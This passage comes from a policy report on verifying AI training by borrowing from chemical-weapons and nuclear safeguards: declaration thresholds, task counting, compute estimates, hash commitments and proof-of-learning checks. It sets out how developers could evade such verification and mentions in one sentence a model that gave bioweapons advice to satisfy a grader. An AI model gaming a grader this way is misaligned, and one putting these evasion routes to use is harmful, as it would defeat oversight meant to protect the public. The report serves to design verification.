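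Having two thresholds also keeps costs down. For Schedule 2 the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, and a company between the two files a declaration but receives no routine inspections. For Schedule 3 the ratio is under seven. The annex also caps routine inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined, in any one country, at three plus 5% of the declared sites or 20 a year, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites gets at most eight inspections a year, and a country with 1,000 gets at most 20, or one site in fifty.

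The chemical thresholds are a compromise between governments and manufacturers as much as a scientific judgement. The compromise is defensible, because the chemical industry would probably never have cooperated with a regime that required every workshop to report. To set a threshold for training environments, a regulator will have to decide how much paperwork AI companies should do, as well as study how dangerous the environments are.

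### Significant quantities of nuclear material

The nuclear regime instead starts from how much material would be enough for a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which the possibility of building a bomb cannot be ruled out. The figures are higher than the minimum needed for a bomb because they allow for material lost during manufacture. The glossary also estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn each form of material into the metal parts of a weapon.

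| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

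Uranium is measured by the weight of its useful isotope, uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. The glossary sets the significant quantity of natural uranium at 10 tonnes, which contains about 70 kg of uranium-235. This means an owner can't make a holding look smaller by describing it differently, and 10 tonnes of natural uranium isn't treated as 400 times as serious as 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

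A state with an ordinary safeguards agreement must report amounts much smaller than a significant quantity, which is used to set the inspection goal rather than the threshold for declaration. To meet the quantity part of that goal, inspectors must do enough at a facility to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more between two successive stocktakings. To meet the timeliness part, they must also visit often enough during the year to rule out a sudden diversion of that size. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by NPEC, a non-proliferation think tank in Washington, the time inspectors have to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium oxide every few weeks, but can leave a store of low-enriched reactor fuel for much longer.

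The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built all the necessary plants, tested its methods on substitute metals and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. It relaxes this assumption, and may accept a longer detection time, only if it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The glossary also defines protracted diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity between two stocktakings. Inspectors therefore total the losses over the whole period, so taking 1 kg of plutonium on eight occasions counts the same as taking 8 kg at once.

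### The small quantities protocol

Full safeguards would be wasted effort in the many countries that have almost no nuclear material. In 1974 the IAEA published a standard text for them, the small quantities protocol. A state qualified if it held less material than certain limits in its safeguards agreement and had none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most of the agreement's procedures for as long as the state qualified.

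The suspended procedures included the ones that could have shown whether the state qualified. It didn't have to send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material or let inspectors in. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain that the IAEA could not verify a state's eligibility and in effect granted the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the claim. Without such information, the IAEA could not have distinguished a state that had quietly bought too much uranium from one that had bought none.

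The IAEA's board decided in September 2005 that the original small quantities protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. It approved a revised version that keeps most of the exemption but restores the requirement for an initial report and the inspectors' right to visit. The revised protocol also stops applying as soon as a state decides to build a nuclear facility, well before any material arrives.

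States have been slow to switch because each one has to agree to the change. The IAEA reported that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their old protocols between July 2024 and June 2025, almost 20 years after the board's decision, and that Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in the same period.

Any rule for AI environments will need an exemption for small developers. In the earlier case, the size of the exemption was a smaller problem than the loss of any way to check who deserved it. A better exemption would require a small developer to file a short statement of what it holds and answer questions about it, which a student could probably do in ten minutes. The wording also needs care from the start, because a regulator may find it very hard to withdraw an exemption once developers depend on it.

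### What is the quantity of an environment?

Chemical thresholds are set by weight, which has no obvious equivalent for software. The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement mostly set thresholds for performance instead, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a computer, so a single copy can need an export licence. A regulator who wanted to exempt small holdings would have to choose a unit to count.

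A large public release shows how hard it would be to count environments. In July 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and makes training software, published a collection for training agents to write software, operate a command line and search the web. *Scaling Agentic RL* has "365,000+ Environments" in its title, but the text describes about 365,000 *tasks*, grouped into 23 task sets that all run through one programming interface. The company also hosts about 135,000 container images, which are packaged copies of the files and programs a task needs to start. A developer who used the whole collection could honestly declare 1, 23, about 135,000 or about 365,000 environments.

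The figure of 23 also depends on what counts as an environment. In Prime Intellect's software, an environment consists of a task set, a harness (the program that gives the model its tools and passes its actions on) and a runtime, where everything runs. The roughly 137,600 search tasks come with questions and graders but, with one small exception, no search tool, so the harness has to supply one. A developer that ran all 23 task sets with two different harnesses could say it had 46 environments without writing any new tasks.

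Counting tasks looks more promising, but the same page gives two figures for some sets. SWE-smith has 83,519 tasks in the table and 88,130 in the description, and OpenSWE has 36,884 and 45,320. There may be a good explanation, such as a difference in versions, and nobody was trying to deceive an inspector. Reporting in broad bands would partly solve the problem, as it does for Schedule 3 chemicals, where plants report their output in ranges such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes. With bands that wide, both of SWE-smith's figures would fall in the same one.

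Bands wouldn't help with task quality. Many tasks in public collections are broken: the container image won't start, the test fails even when the answer is right, or the grader passes a model that has done nothing. Prime Intellect checked its software tasks by running each one with a known correct solution, which the grader should pass, and with no solution, which it should fail. This cut SWE-rebench-V2 from 32,079 tasks to 6,275 and the Multi-SWE training set from 4,703 to 2,232.

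Suppose developers had to declare any set of more than 10,000 tasks. A company holding the raw version of SWE-rebench-V2 would have to report it, but a company holding the cleaned version would not, even though the cleaned version is better for training. Prime Intellect's total counts SWE-rebench-V2 at its raw size but another set, Scale-SWE, at its cleaned size of 17,202. Using the cleaned figures for SWE-rebench-V2 and Multi-SWE would reduce the total to about 337,000.

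The nuclear regime solved a similar problem by counting uranium-235 instead of uranium. A regime for training environments could likewise count only working tasks, those whose grader passes the correct solution and fails an empty one. Prime Intellect has released a program that performs this check without a model, so an inspector could run it on a sample of tasks. The check would miss some bad tasks. For example, a grader might pass the known solution but reject another correct one because its error message is worded differently.

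It would be dangerous to copy the chemical rule that exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a listed substance. A low concentration is reassuring in chemistry when the substance is hard to extract. A company might mix 500 tasks that each take a week of bookkeeping into 100,000 short arithmetic questions, a concentration of about 0.5%. Prime Intellect's interface lets a user filter a task set with a line of code, so separating the long tasks would take almost no effort. A threshold for environments should depend on the number of long tasks, regardless of how many other tasks are in the set.

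The number of tasks can also grow without anybody buying more. SWE-smith made its tasks by inserting bugs into working programs and keeping the tests that caught them. Another set in the collection, Terminal-Lego, used a language model to help convert questions from a programmers' website into tasks. A company with a few hundred tasks could also have a generator that produces thousands more overnight. A declaration that covered the tasks but not the generator would be like a chemical declaration that listed stocks but not the plant that makes them.

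### A two-day training run

Prime Intellect also describes a training run that can be used to test thresholds based on computing power. The company trained GLM-4.5-Air, an existing model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the 17,202 programming tasks of Scale-SWE. The run took two days on six computers with Nvidia H200 chips. It was clearly agentic training, since the company's charts show typical attempts of about 33 to 48 turns, in which the model edits files and runs commands.

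A computer of this kind normally holds eight chips, which makes 48 chips in total. Over 48 hours that is 2,304 chip-hours, or about 8.3 million chip-seconds. The H200 has more memory than the older H100 but the same peak speed, 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The run therefore used at most

8.3 × 10⁶ seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 8.2 × 10²¹ operations.

The true figure is probably well below that, because chips rarely reach their peak speed for long.

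Prime Intellect's run used less than a thousandth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission. Two days of this work would add under 0.1% to the total for a model already near that threshold. The threshold is a reasonable way to find the largest models, but a developer could turn a chat model into an agent without noticeably raising the total.

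The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has much lower limits, but the run is still below them. The run uses fewer than the 10²² operations at which a developer needs approval, and twelve runs of this size would fit below the 10²³ ceiling on further training of an existing model. Neither the definitions nor the article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model count toward a combined total. On a literal reading, a developer could train a model for two days every week for a year and never need approval. Adding up the runs over a fixed period, as nuclear inspectors do with losses between two stocktakings, would close this gap.

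The method of counting also matters. The draft counts total operations in the number format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A chip like the H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If Prime Intellect had run the same chips for the same two days at peak 8-bit speed, the count would have been about 1.6 × 10²², and the run would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft also leaves unclear how much of a reinforcement-learning run to count. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, but many of the operations in such a run generate the model's attempts, and a developer could argue that these don't count.

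The draft's rule on chips would have covered the run. Any cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s must be in a declared facility and monitored, and 48 chips is three times that. But 16 chips could have done the same work in six days. To discourage people from splitting up clusters, the draft counts chips in different buildings as one cluster if they are networked to work on the same job. It has no similar rule for a developer who runs a small cluster for longer, except that 10²² operations would take that cluster about a week. Scher and colleagues regard models trained at that scale with today's methods as harmless so far, but they mean models trained from scratch. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continues, two days on 48 chips in 2028 would do what takes 18 days in 2026.

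Computing per task can vary so much that a regulator can't convert a number of tasks into an amount of computing. At $2.50 per chip-hour, Prime Intellect's run cost under $6,000, or about 33 cents a task if it used each of the 17,202 tasks at least once. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends $2,400 on computing per task, roughly 7,000 times as much. Mechanize has an interest in environments looking cheap next to computing, but both figures could be right, because frontier labs train much larger models and make many more attempts at each task.

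### Holding environments or using them

The Convention limits possession only for Schedule 1. For Schedules 2 and 3, its thresholds apply to activity, so a warehouse doesn't reach the production threshold by storing 50 tonnes of phosgene made elsewhere. A threshold for training environments could likewise apply to either holdings or activity. A big advantage of a threshold on holdings is that a regulator can apply it before training starts.

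A threshold on holdings has serious disadvantages, though. Anyone can install one of Prime Intellect's task sets with a single command, so a student could accidentally exceed it in an afternoon. A large developer might hold almost nothing, because Prime Intellect's servers store the container images and run the tasks. It could also delete its copies before the declaration was due and download them again afterwards. The size of a holding also has no clear relationship to the harm it can do. Anthropic used only 80 environments in the experiment that produced a model willing to give bioweapons advice to satisfy a grader.

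Counting attempts would be closer to what a regulator wants to know. A student who runs five tasks with 20 attempts each makes 100 attempts. A company that puts the 200 spreadsheet tasks through ten rounds of training, with 64 attempts per task in each round, makes 128,000. Renaming columns or cloning the workbook wouldn't change either figure. But an attempt can be anything from a single search to a week of bookkeeping, so the rule should probably count the model's actions across all attempts instead. Developers could still lower that count with scripts that bundle 50 clicks into one action. The best evidence is also in the developer's own logs, which the developer can edit.

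Computing power is harder to hide, since the company that owns the chips also has records. But it is a crude measure, because a strong model needs less training than a weak one to reach the same skill, and because it doesn't distinguish agentic training from training on algebra. Using both measures seems better than using either alone. A developer might have to report once its agentic training in a year exceeds either a number of actions or an amount of computing, with inspection thresholds ten times higher, as in Schedule 2. If the reporting threshold were 10²¹ operations, a run like Prime Intellect's would have to be declared but would not be inspected, while twelve such runs in a year could lead to an inspection. These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has published the evidence needed to choose them, such as how much agentic training it takes to turn a tool into something a government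 would call an autonomous agent.

Whatever the threshold, reports filed after the event would come too late. The shortest nuclear conversion time in the glossary is seven to ten days, which assumes that everything else is ready. On the same assumption, with the model, chips and training code in place, a developer could go from holding a set of tasks to having a trained agent in two days. Scheduled visits could not keep up with that. The Convention's rules on planned activity are a better precedent. Plants that expect to exceed the Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 thresholds must declare their plans at least 60 days before the year begins, and any activity they add later at least five days before it starts. Prime Intellect's training run was shorter than that five-day notice period.

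## What a declaration says and how inspectors check it

An ink maker that uses 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is above the declaration threshold, and reports to its country's national authority rather than to the OPCW. Britain's authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how the authority collects figures from companies, universities and government bodies and sends them to the OPCW on a fixed timetable. The OPCW therefore gets declarations only from governments, and relies on each one having a law that requires companies to report.

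### Forms for the past year and the next

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for national authorities, describes two reports a state has to make for each year. The state has to forecast its plants' activity 60 days before the year begins, and report what they actually did within 90 days of the year's end. The British authority would report by early November 2026 how much thiodiglycol the ink maker plans to use in 2027, and by the end of March 2028 how much it used. With both figures, OPCW staff can time a visit for when the plant is working and ask why a forecast was badly wrong.

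The handbook defines a plant as a fairly self-contained building or area where chemical work happens, and a plant site as everything in one place under one operational control, including warehouses, laboratories and offices. The state names the site, describes each plant, and gives the weight of every Schedule 2 chemical that the site made, processed, consumed, imported or exported. For the coming year, it also gives the dates of the work, preferably to within three months. The weight includes only the chemical itself, so if a plant used 12 tonnes of a 65% solution, the state reports 7.80 tonnes.

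A similar form for the spreadsheet clone could name the developer and the model, and give the number of tasks, the tools, the longest attempt allowed, and the amount of training done in the past year and planned for the next. The "site" is harder to define, because the task files might be on a hosting company's servers in one country and the chips in another. The useful part of the handbook's definition is "one operational control", which for training would mean control by the company that decides what the run does, wherever the machines are.

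### Late and missing forms

In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that reported past activity met the deadline, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). Forecasts arrive more promptly. Of the 41 states with activities to declare for 2025, 39 sent at least part of the forecast on time, according to a separate OPCW status report (2025).

The five-day notice for extra activity, the closest precedent for a short training run, works poorly. Many states miss it, and the OPCW often learns of the extra work only from the next annual report or during an inspection. Some plants operate for several years before anybody declares them, and the state then reports only the latest year. A site whose output falls below the threshold often disappears from the forms, so OPCW staff can't tell whether output fell or the state forgot to declare the site. The handbook recommends that states list such sites anyway.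 An AI regulator could avoid this problem by requiring any developer that has declared once to file the next year too, even if it has nothing to report.

Errors or gaps in a form sometimes leave the OPCW unable to tell whether it may inspect a plant. It then writes to the state and sends a reminder after 60 days. If the state still hasn't answered after 90 days, the staff tell the organisation's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. In those 90 days, a developer could complete 45 two-day runs like Prime Intellect's.

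### Matching importers with exporters

The OPCW can also check one state's figures against another's. Each state reports the total amount of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it exported to or imported from each other country. If Germany reports exporting 50 tonnes of a chemical to Brazil, Brazil should report importing 50 tonnes of it from Germany.

The figures usually don't agree. States declared 1,613 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, of which 807 were above the threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807, or about 70%, involving 89 states. The handbook lists mostly mundane causes. A cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states count it in different years. One state counts a weak mixture and the other doesn't, or a clerk confuses kilograms with tonnes. Some countries have no law that lets the authority collect the data, and some traders and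 customs officers don't know about the declaration requirement. Members agreed voluntary definitions of "import" and "export" in 2008 to reduce the mismatches, but most transfers above the threshold still didn't match in 2023.

When 70% of records disagree, mostly for innocent reasons, a disagreement is weak evidence that somebody has diverted a chemical. Matching works much better for Schedule 1, where states declared only 29 transfers for 2023 and both the sending and receiving states had notified and declared 28 of them.

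The trade in training environments looks more like Schedule 1 in this respect. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 specialist vendors with one to three customers each, which suggests around 100 trading relationships. A regulator could compare the vendors' sales with the labs' purchases by hand. Both sides would need to count in the same unit, since otherwise one might report a single environment and the other 200 tasks for the same sale. The comparison would still miss environments that labs build in-house and copies transferred without an invoice.

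### Inspections of chemical plants

In 2024 the OPCW made 200 inspections of industrial sites.

| Type of site | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 229 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 755 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 98 |
| Other chemical production | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 1,141 |

Inspectors visited 39% of the Schedule 1 sites but 3% of the sites in the last two rows. At that rate, they would visit an average site in those rows about once every 33 years. At a Schedule 2 site, the treaty requires inspectors to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, that quantities match the declaration and that none of the chemical has gone to a banned use. Inspectors analysed chemical samples in only six of the year's 200 inspections.

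The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, although 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 inspections, more than half, they recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Three sites had been declared incorrectly and turned out not to be subject to inspection. These results are what one would expect if nearly every state complied, but it's hard to know how reassuring they are, because a state that was cheating would be unlikely to do so at a declared site. In practice, routine inspections mostly improve the declarations, which is useful because the OPCW uses declarations to choose its next inspections.

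The number of inspections also depends on money and travel. The OPCW made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It had not returned to the old level by 2024, and in March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) was still asking for the 241 to be restored. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general told members that about 20 million euros of the year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. An AI regime would face the same problem if its inspectors depended on yearly contributions from the governments they inspect.

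### Design information and Code 3.1

A state begins its nuclear declaration before the plant exists, by submitting a design information questionnaire to the IAEA. The agency's guide for states (IAEA, 2016) describes the questionnaire as one of the most important documents for safeguards. It covers the plant's layout, the form and location of the nuclear material, the material's route through the building, and the operator's methods for measuring it and taking stock. The state also supplies drawings, photographs and process diagrams. The IAEA uses the answers to decide where to put its cameras and other equipment, which of the operator's instruments to test, and where to draw the boundaries for accounting.

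The deadlines come from Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements attached to a state's safeguards agreement. The modified version now in use requires preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build a plant or authorises its construction, whichever comes first. The state should send the first full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and one with as-built drawings at least 180 days before the plant receives nuclear material. The original Code 3.1 required only the last of these submissions, so a state could almost finish a plant before telling inspectors anything.

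A matching rule for environments would make a developer report when it decides to train an agent, which would give much earlier warning than a report on a finished run. But a small team can start training on a task set the day after deciding to, whereas a decision to build a reactor involves ministers, loans and contractors. Early notice would suit larger projects better, such as commissioning several thousand tasks from a vendor, because those need a budget and a contract.

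A regulator could copy two other features of the nuclear system. Some states set "hold points" in the licensing process, at which the operator must update its design information. The regulator could likewise require an AI developer to file an update before loading a new set of long tasks onto a training cluster. The IAEA and the state also agree, for each plant, which kinds of change the operator must report in advance. For the spreadsheet clone, these could include a longer horizon or a new network connection, but not a renamed column.

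### Accounting for nuclear material

Once a plant is running, its operator keeps accounts for one or more material balance areas. Each is a zone where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take an inventory of what is inside. A power reactor is usually a single area containing the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pond. A fuel factory may have three, so that the area where workers handle powder and pellets is separate from the storerooms.

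The state sends the IAEA three kinds of report. Inventory change reports, often monthly, list what came in and went out. A physical inventory listing, usually made about once a year, records what the operator found at a stocktaking. A material balance report compares the two. The reports use standard codes, and one accepted format, based on the punched cards of the early 1970s, still limits batch names to eight characters. The codes are clumsy, but a common format lets the IAEA compare plants all over the world.

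The comparison produces a figure called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium. It receives a delivery that the sender weighed at 50 kg and the plant weighs at 52 kg. It records the 2 kg difference separately and uses its own figure. It ships 40 kg and finds 110 kg at the stocktaking. The material unaccounted for is 100 + 52 − 40 − 110 = 2 kg.

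If inspectors measure 2 kg less nuclear material than the records show, nobody has necessarily stolen it, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly wrong. Inspectors therefore estimate the combined measurement error. If its standard deviation is 3 kg, a 2 kg shortfall is ordinary. If the standard deviation is 1 kg, a shortfall of 2 kg or more would arise by chance in only about one balance in 44, and the IAEA would want an explanation.

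Repeated small gaps are more revealing than a single one, because chance errors should scatter around zero and partly cancel. If a plant's yearly errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 kg, their total over nine years has a standard deviation of 3 kg. A plant that came out 1 kg short in each of those years would be 9 kg short, three times that. The IAEA describes a plant processing highly enriched uranium where the running total kept growing for several years, which worried both the agency and the state. The operator reviewed its measurements with them and found that a major cause was uranium in waste that nobody had measured properly, which was a fault in the plant's records and not a theft.

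The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a combined error of 1%, the standard deviation would be 80 kg. A loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations for inspectors to catch it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. That is roughly 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. Inspectors back up the accounts with cameras and with seals that show whether anybody has opened a container since the last visit.

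### Why copied files leave no gap

Measurement error hardly matters for separate items such as finished fuel assemblies, because people can count them. At plants that hold only such items, the IAEA generally expects material unaccounted for to be zero. Training tasks are also separate items, so accounts of them might seem easy to keep.

Accounts of training environments modelled on those for nuclear material would be easy to keep but almost worthless. Nuclear accounts take the opening stock, add what came in, then subtract what went out and the closing stock, so a positive result means material is missing. Suppose a developer starts the year with 200 spreadsheet tasks, and an employee copies them all to a laptop and gives them to another company. The 200 tasks are still there at the stocktaking, so the result is 200 + 0 − 0 − 200 = 0, the same as if nothing had happened. If the developer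 sells a copy and records a shipment, the result is 200 + 0 − 200 − 200 = −200, as though 200 tasks had appeared from nowhere. The formula works for uranium because a kilogram that has gone somewhere else is no longer in the store. It also works for uranium burned in a reactor, since operators can calculate and report how much was used up and how much plutonium it produced.

Computing time is a little like uranium, because a chip that spends an hour on one job can't spend the same hour on another. A company with 48 chips has 48 × 24 × 365 = 420,480 chip-hours in a year. If it can account for only 400,000 of them, the missing 20,480, or about 5%, would be enough for almost nine runs like Prime Intellect's. The company could claim that the chips were idle, and electricity records would help to test that claim. But this accounting would show only how much training could be missing, not what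 it involved, and it wouldn't cover chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

### How many tasks to check

Inspectors can sample files as well as they can sample nuclear fuel. Suppose a company declares 365,000 tasks, as many as in Prime Intellect's collection, and says they are all short, when some require the model to keep a firm's books for a week. An inspector can check the claim by drawing tasks at random and comparing each one with its description.

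If N is the number of declared tasks and the inspector checks n of them, each task has a chance n/N of being in the sample. When d tasks are misdescribed, the chance that the sample misses all of them is approximately (1 − n/N)^d. To keep that chance down to a chosen value β, the inspector sets the two equal and solves for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

This formula is the standard approximation. The exact chance of missing every misdescribed task is very slightly smaller, so the formula gives a sample slightly larger than needed. For a 5% chance of a miss, β = 0.05. With 1,000 misdescribed tasks, 0.05^(1/1,000) is about 0.99701, so inspectors would check 365,000 × 0.00299, or about 1,090 tasks.

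| Misdescribed tasks among 365,000 | Checks for a 5% chance of missing them all | Checks for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,090 | 250 |
| 100 | 10,800 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 94,500 | 24,400 |
| 1 | 347,000 | 182,500 |

If a person needs ten minutes to read a task and its grader, 1,090 checks take about 23 working days. That is about two OPCW inspections of industrial sites, which average 11 inspector-days each. The 10,800 checks would take about 225 working days, or about 20 inspections, for a single company. A language model could do much of the reading, but the inspectors would then have to trust the model. Inspectors can look for some faults without sampling, for instance by running Prime Intellect's grader-checking program on every task.

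The IAEA's guide recommends that states sort an inventory into groups of similar items before drawing up a sampling plan. Grouping tasks can likewise reduce the number of checks. If the inspector has good reason to think that 100 misdescribed tasks are all in one set of 20,000, the formula gives 590 checks instead of 10,800. But a developer who can predict which sets the inspector will check most closely would put the misdescribed tasks in the others, so every set needs some chance of being checked.

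Checking a sample of the declared tasks can test correctness, meaning whether what the company declared is true, but not completeness, meaning whether it declared everything it should have. If the company keeps its week-long bookkeeping tasks on another server and never mentions them, an inspector could read all 365,000 declared tasks and find nothing wrong.

### Committing to files in advance

Inspectors also need to know that the files they sample are the ones the company declared. A seal would confirm this at a nuclear store, and the nearest equivalent for files is a hash. The OPCW already uses hashes in a small way, asking states that submit electronic declarations to include an MD5 checksum for each data file. MD5 is fine for catching accidental damage, but it would be a bad choice against a dishonest developer, because researchers worked out more than 20 years ago how to make two different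 files with the same MD5 checksum. Newer methods such as SHA-256 don't have this known weakness.

Before training starts, the developer would compute a hash for each task, then combine the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single string was left. It would send only that string to the regulator. If an inspector later asked for task number 200,417, the developer would hand over the task with about 19 other hashes, enough to recompute the final string. A match would prove that the task was in the original set and had not been changed since. The regulator would learn nothing about the other 364,999 tasks, provided the developer had added random characters to each file before hashing it, so that nobody could check a guess at its contents against the hash. This would help protect trade secrets, which chemical and nuclear inspectors protect through managed access rules.

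The commitment costs almost nothing and needs no new technology, but it proves only that the files existed when it was made and haven't changed since. The developer could commit to 365,000 harmless tasks and train on something else.

### Logs and re-running part of a run

To connect the files with the model, an inspector needs records of the training itself. A useful log would list every attempt, with its task, the model's actions and the score. If the developer sent the regulator a hash of each day's entries, an inspector could detect later edits to the log, but not entries that were false when written.

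Re-running part of the training would be a stronger check. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed the basic idea. A developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, along with the data used between them. For the spreadsheet tasks, the inspector would pick two neighbouring checkpoints, run the grader again on the saved attempts to confirm the scores, and repeat the calculations that turned those scores into changes in the weights. If the result matches the second checkpoint, the declared attempts explain the change in the weights. If the developer had also trained on secret bookkeeping tasks between the two checkpoints, the result should not match.

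The check can therefore find tasks missing from the declared record of a run, which a sample of files can't do. It works only if the checkpoints form an unbroken chain from a model the inspectors already know, such as the public GLM-4.5-Air, to the model the developer releases. Repeating 1% of Prime Intellect's run would take about 23 chip-hours, which would cost less than $60 at $2.50 an hour. But if the developer had cheated in only one of 100 stretches, repeating one stretch at random would find it 1% of the time, and an inspector would need to repeat 95 of them to have a 95% chance.

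Exact repetition is also difficult. Chips round their sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they do them, so an honest re-run gives slightly different weights, and the inspector has to allow some tolerance. A cheat can hide within that tolerance, just as one can hide within the measurement error in a nuclear material balance. Fang and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways to forge a training record that take little computation and would pass such checks. They concluded that a provably secure version would need a better theoretical understanding of training than anyone has. Their forger was claiming credit for a stolen model, not hiding a few tasks, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on re-running alone.

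In RL, the attempts are supposed to come from the model under training, but a developer could take worked examples from a stronger model and log them as the trained model's own. An inspector could test for this by calculating how likely the saved checkpoint was to produce each logged action. A long series of actions that the checkpoint would almost never have chosen would be suspicious.

### What is ready

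In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, and Lisa Thiergart concluded that many of the ideal technical methods weren't yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, could often replace them. Verification would then depend mainly on how much access governments are willing to give. That's plausible for large data centers, but access helps less with a two-day run on 48 rented chips, which could end before inspectors arrived.

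*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but they caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. The layers that rely on people need the least new engineering and are the most likely to reveal an undeclared environment, since the engineers who wrote its tasks would know about it.

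For listing training environments, the proposal's scope is a bigger limitation than its readiness. Baker and colleagues consider training and deployment that use thousands of advanced chips, but Prime Intellect used 48 such chips to turn an existing model into a better software agent.

### What developers already have to disclose

The EU's AI Act contains the closest thing to a declaration duty for AI training. Since August 2025, companies that provide new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities. It covers the training methods and main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and the computing power used. Developers also have to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these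 duties, including by demanding the documentation and imposing fines.

An official who asked the right questions could learn a good deal about environments from this documentation. A description of what a model is "designed to optimise for" ought to cover its graders, at least in general terms. But the law doesn't require a list of environments, and "number of data points" raises the same counting problem as Prime Intellect's collection. Unlike a chemical declaration, the documentation stays with the company, which keeps it up to date and hands it over on request, so nobody receives a yearly return to compare with the previous year's.

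Small training runs on existing models mostly don't trigger a provider's duties. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Prime Intellect's run was almost certainly far below that. It published the details of its training anyway, to promote its software, but another company could have done the same work without documenting it for anyone.

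Some developers have also promised access that no law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle watch tasks being loaded and training runs starting, which would suit two-day runs much better than a form due 90 days after the end of the year. But voluntary access depends on the company's continued goodwill, and the evaluators might have no right to see a project that the company chose not to mention. An OPCW inspector has a treaty right to enter a declared plant even if its owner objects.

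## Looking for what was never declared

The right to enter a declared plant doesn't help an inspector who suspects that a state has another plant it never mentioned. Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors had very few ways to follow up a suspicion like that.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that they went to two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. At the time, inspectors could generally go only to "strategic points" in declared facilities, according to a 2002 IAEA booklet. They were checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but it entirely omitted the secret programme, which ran partly in the rest of Tuwaitha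 and partly at sites Iraq had never declared.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and related equipment, and told the IAEA to inspect. On 18 April 1991 Iraq denied having any such material. Nine days later it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim. According to an IAEA account republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the list left out two uranium enrichment sites, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, and the sites for developing the weapon itself.

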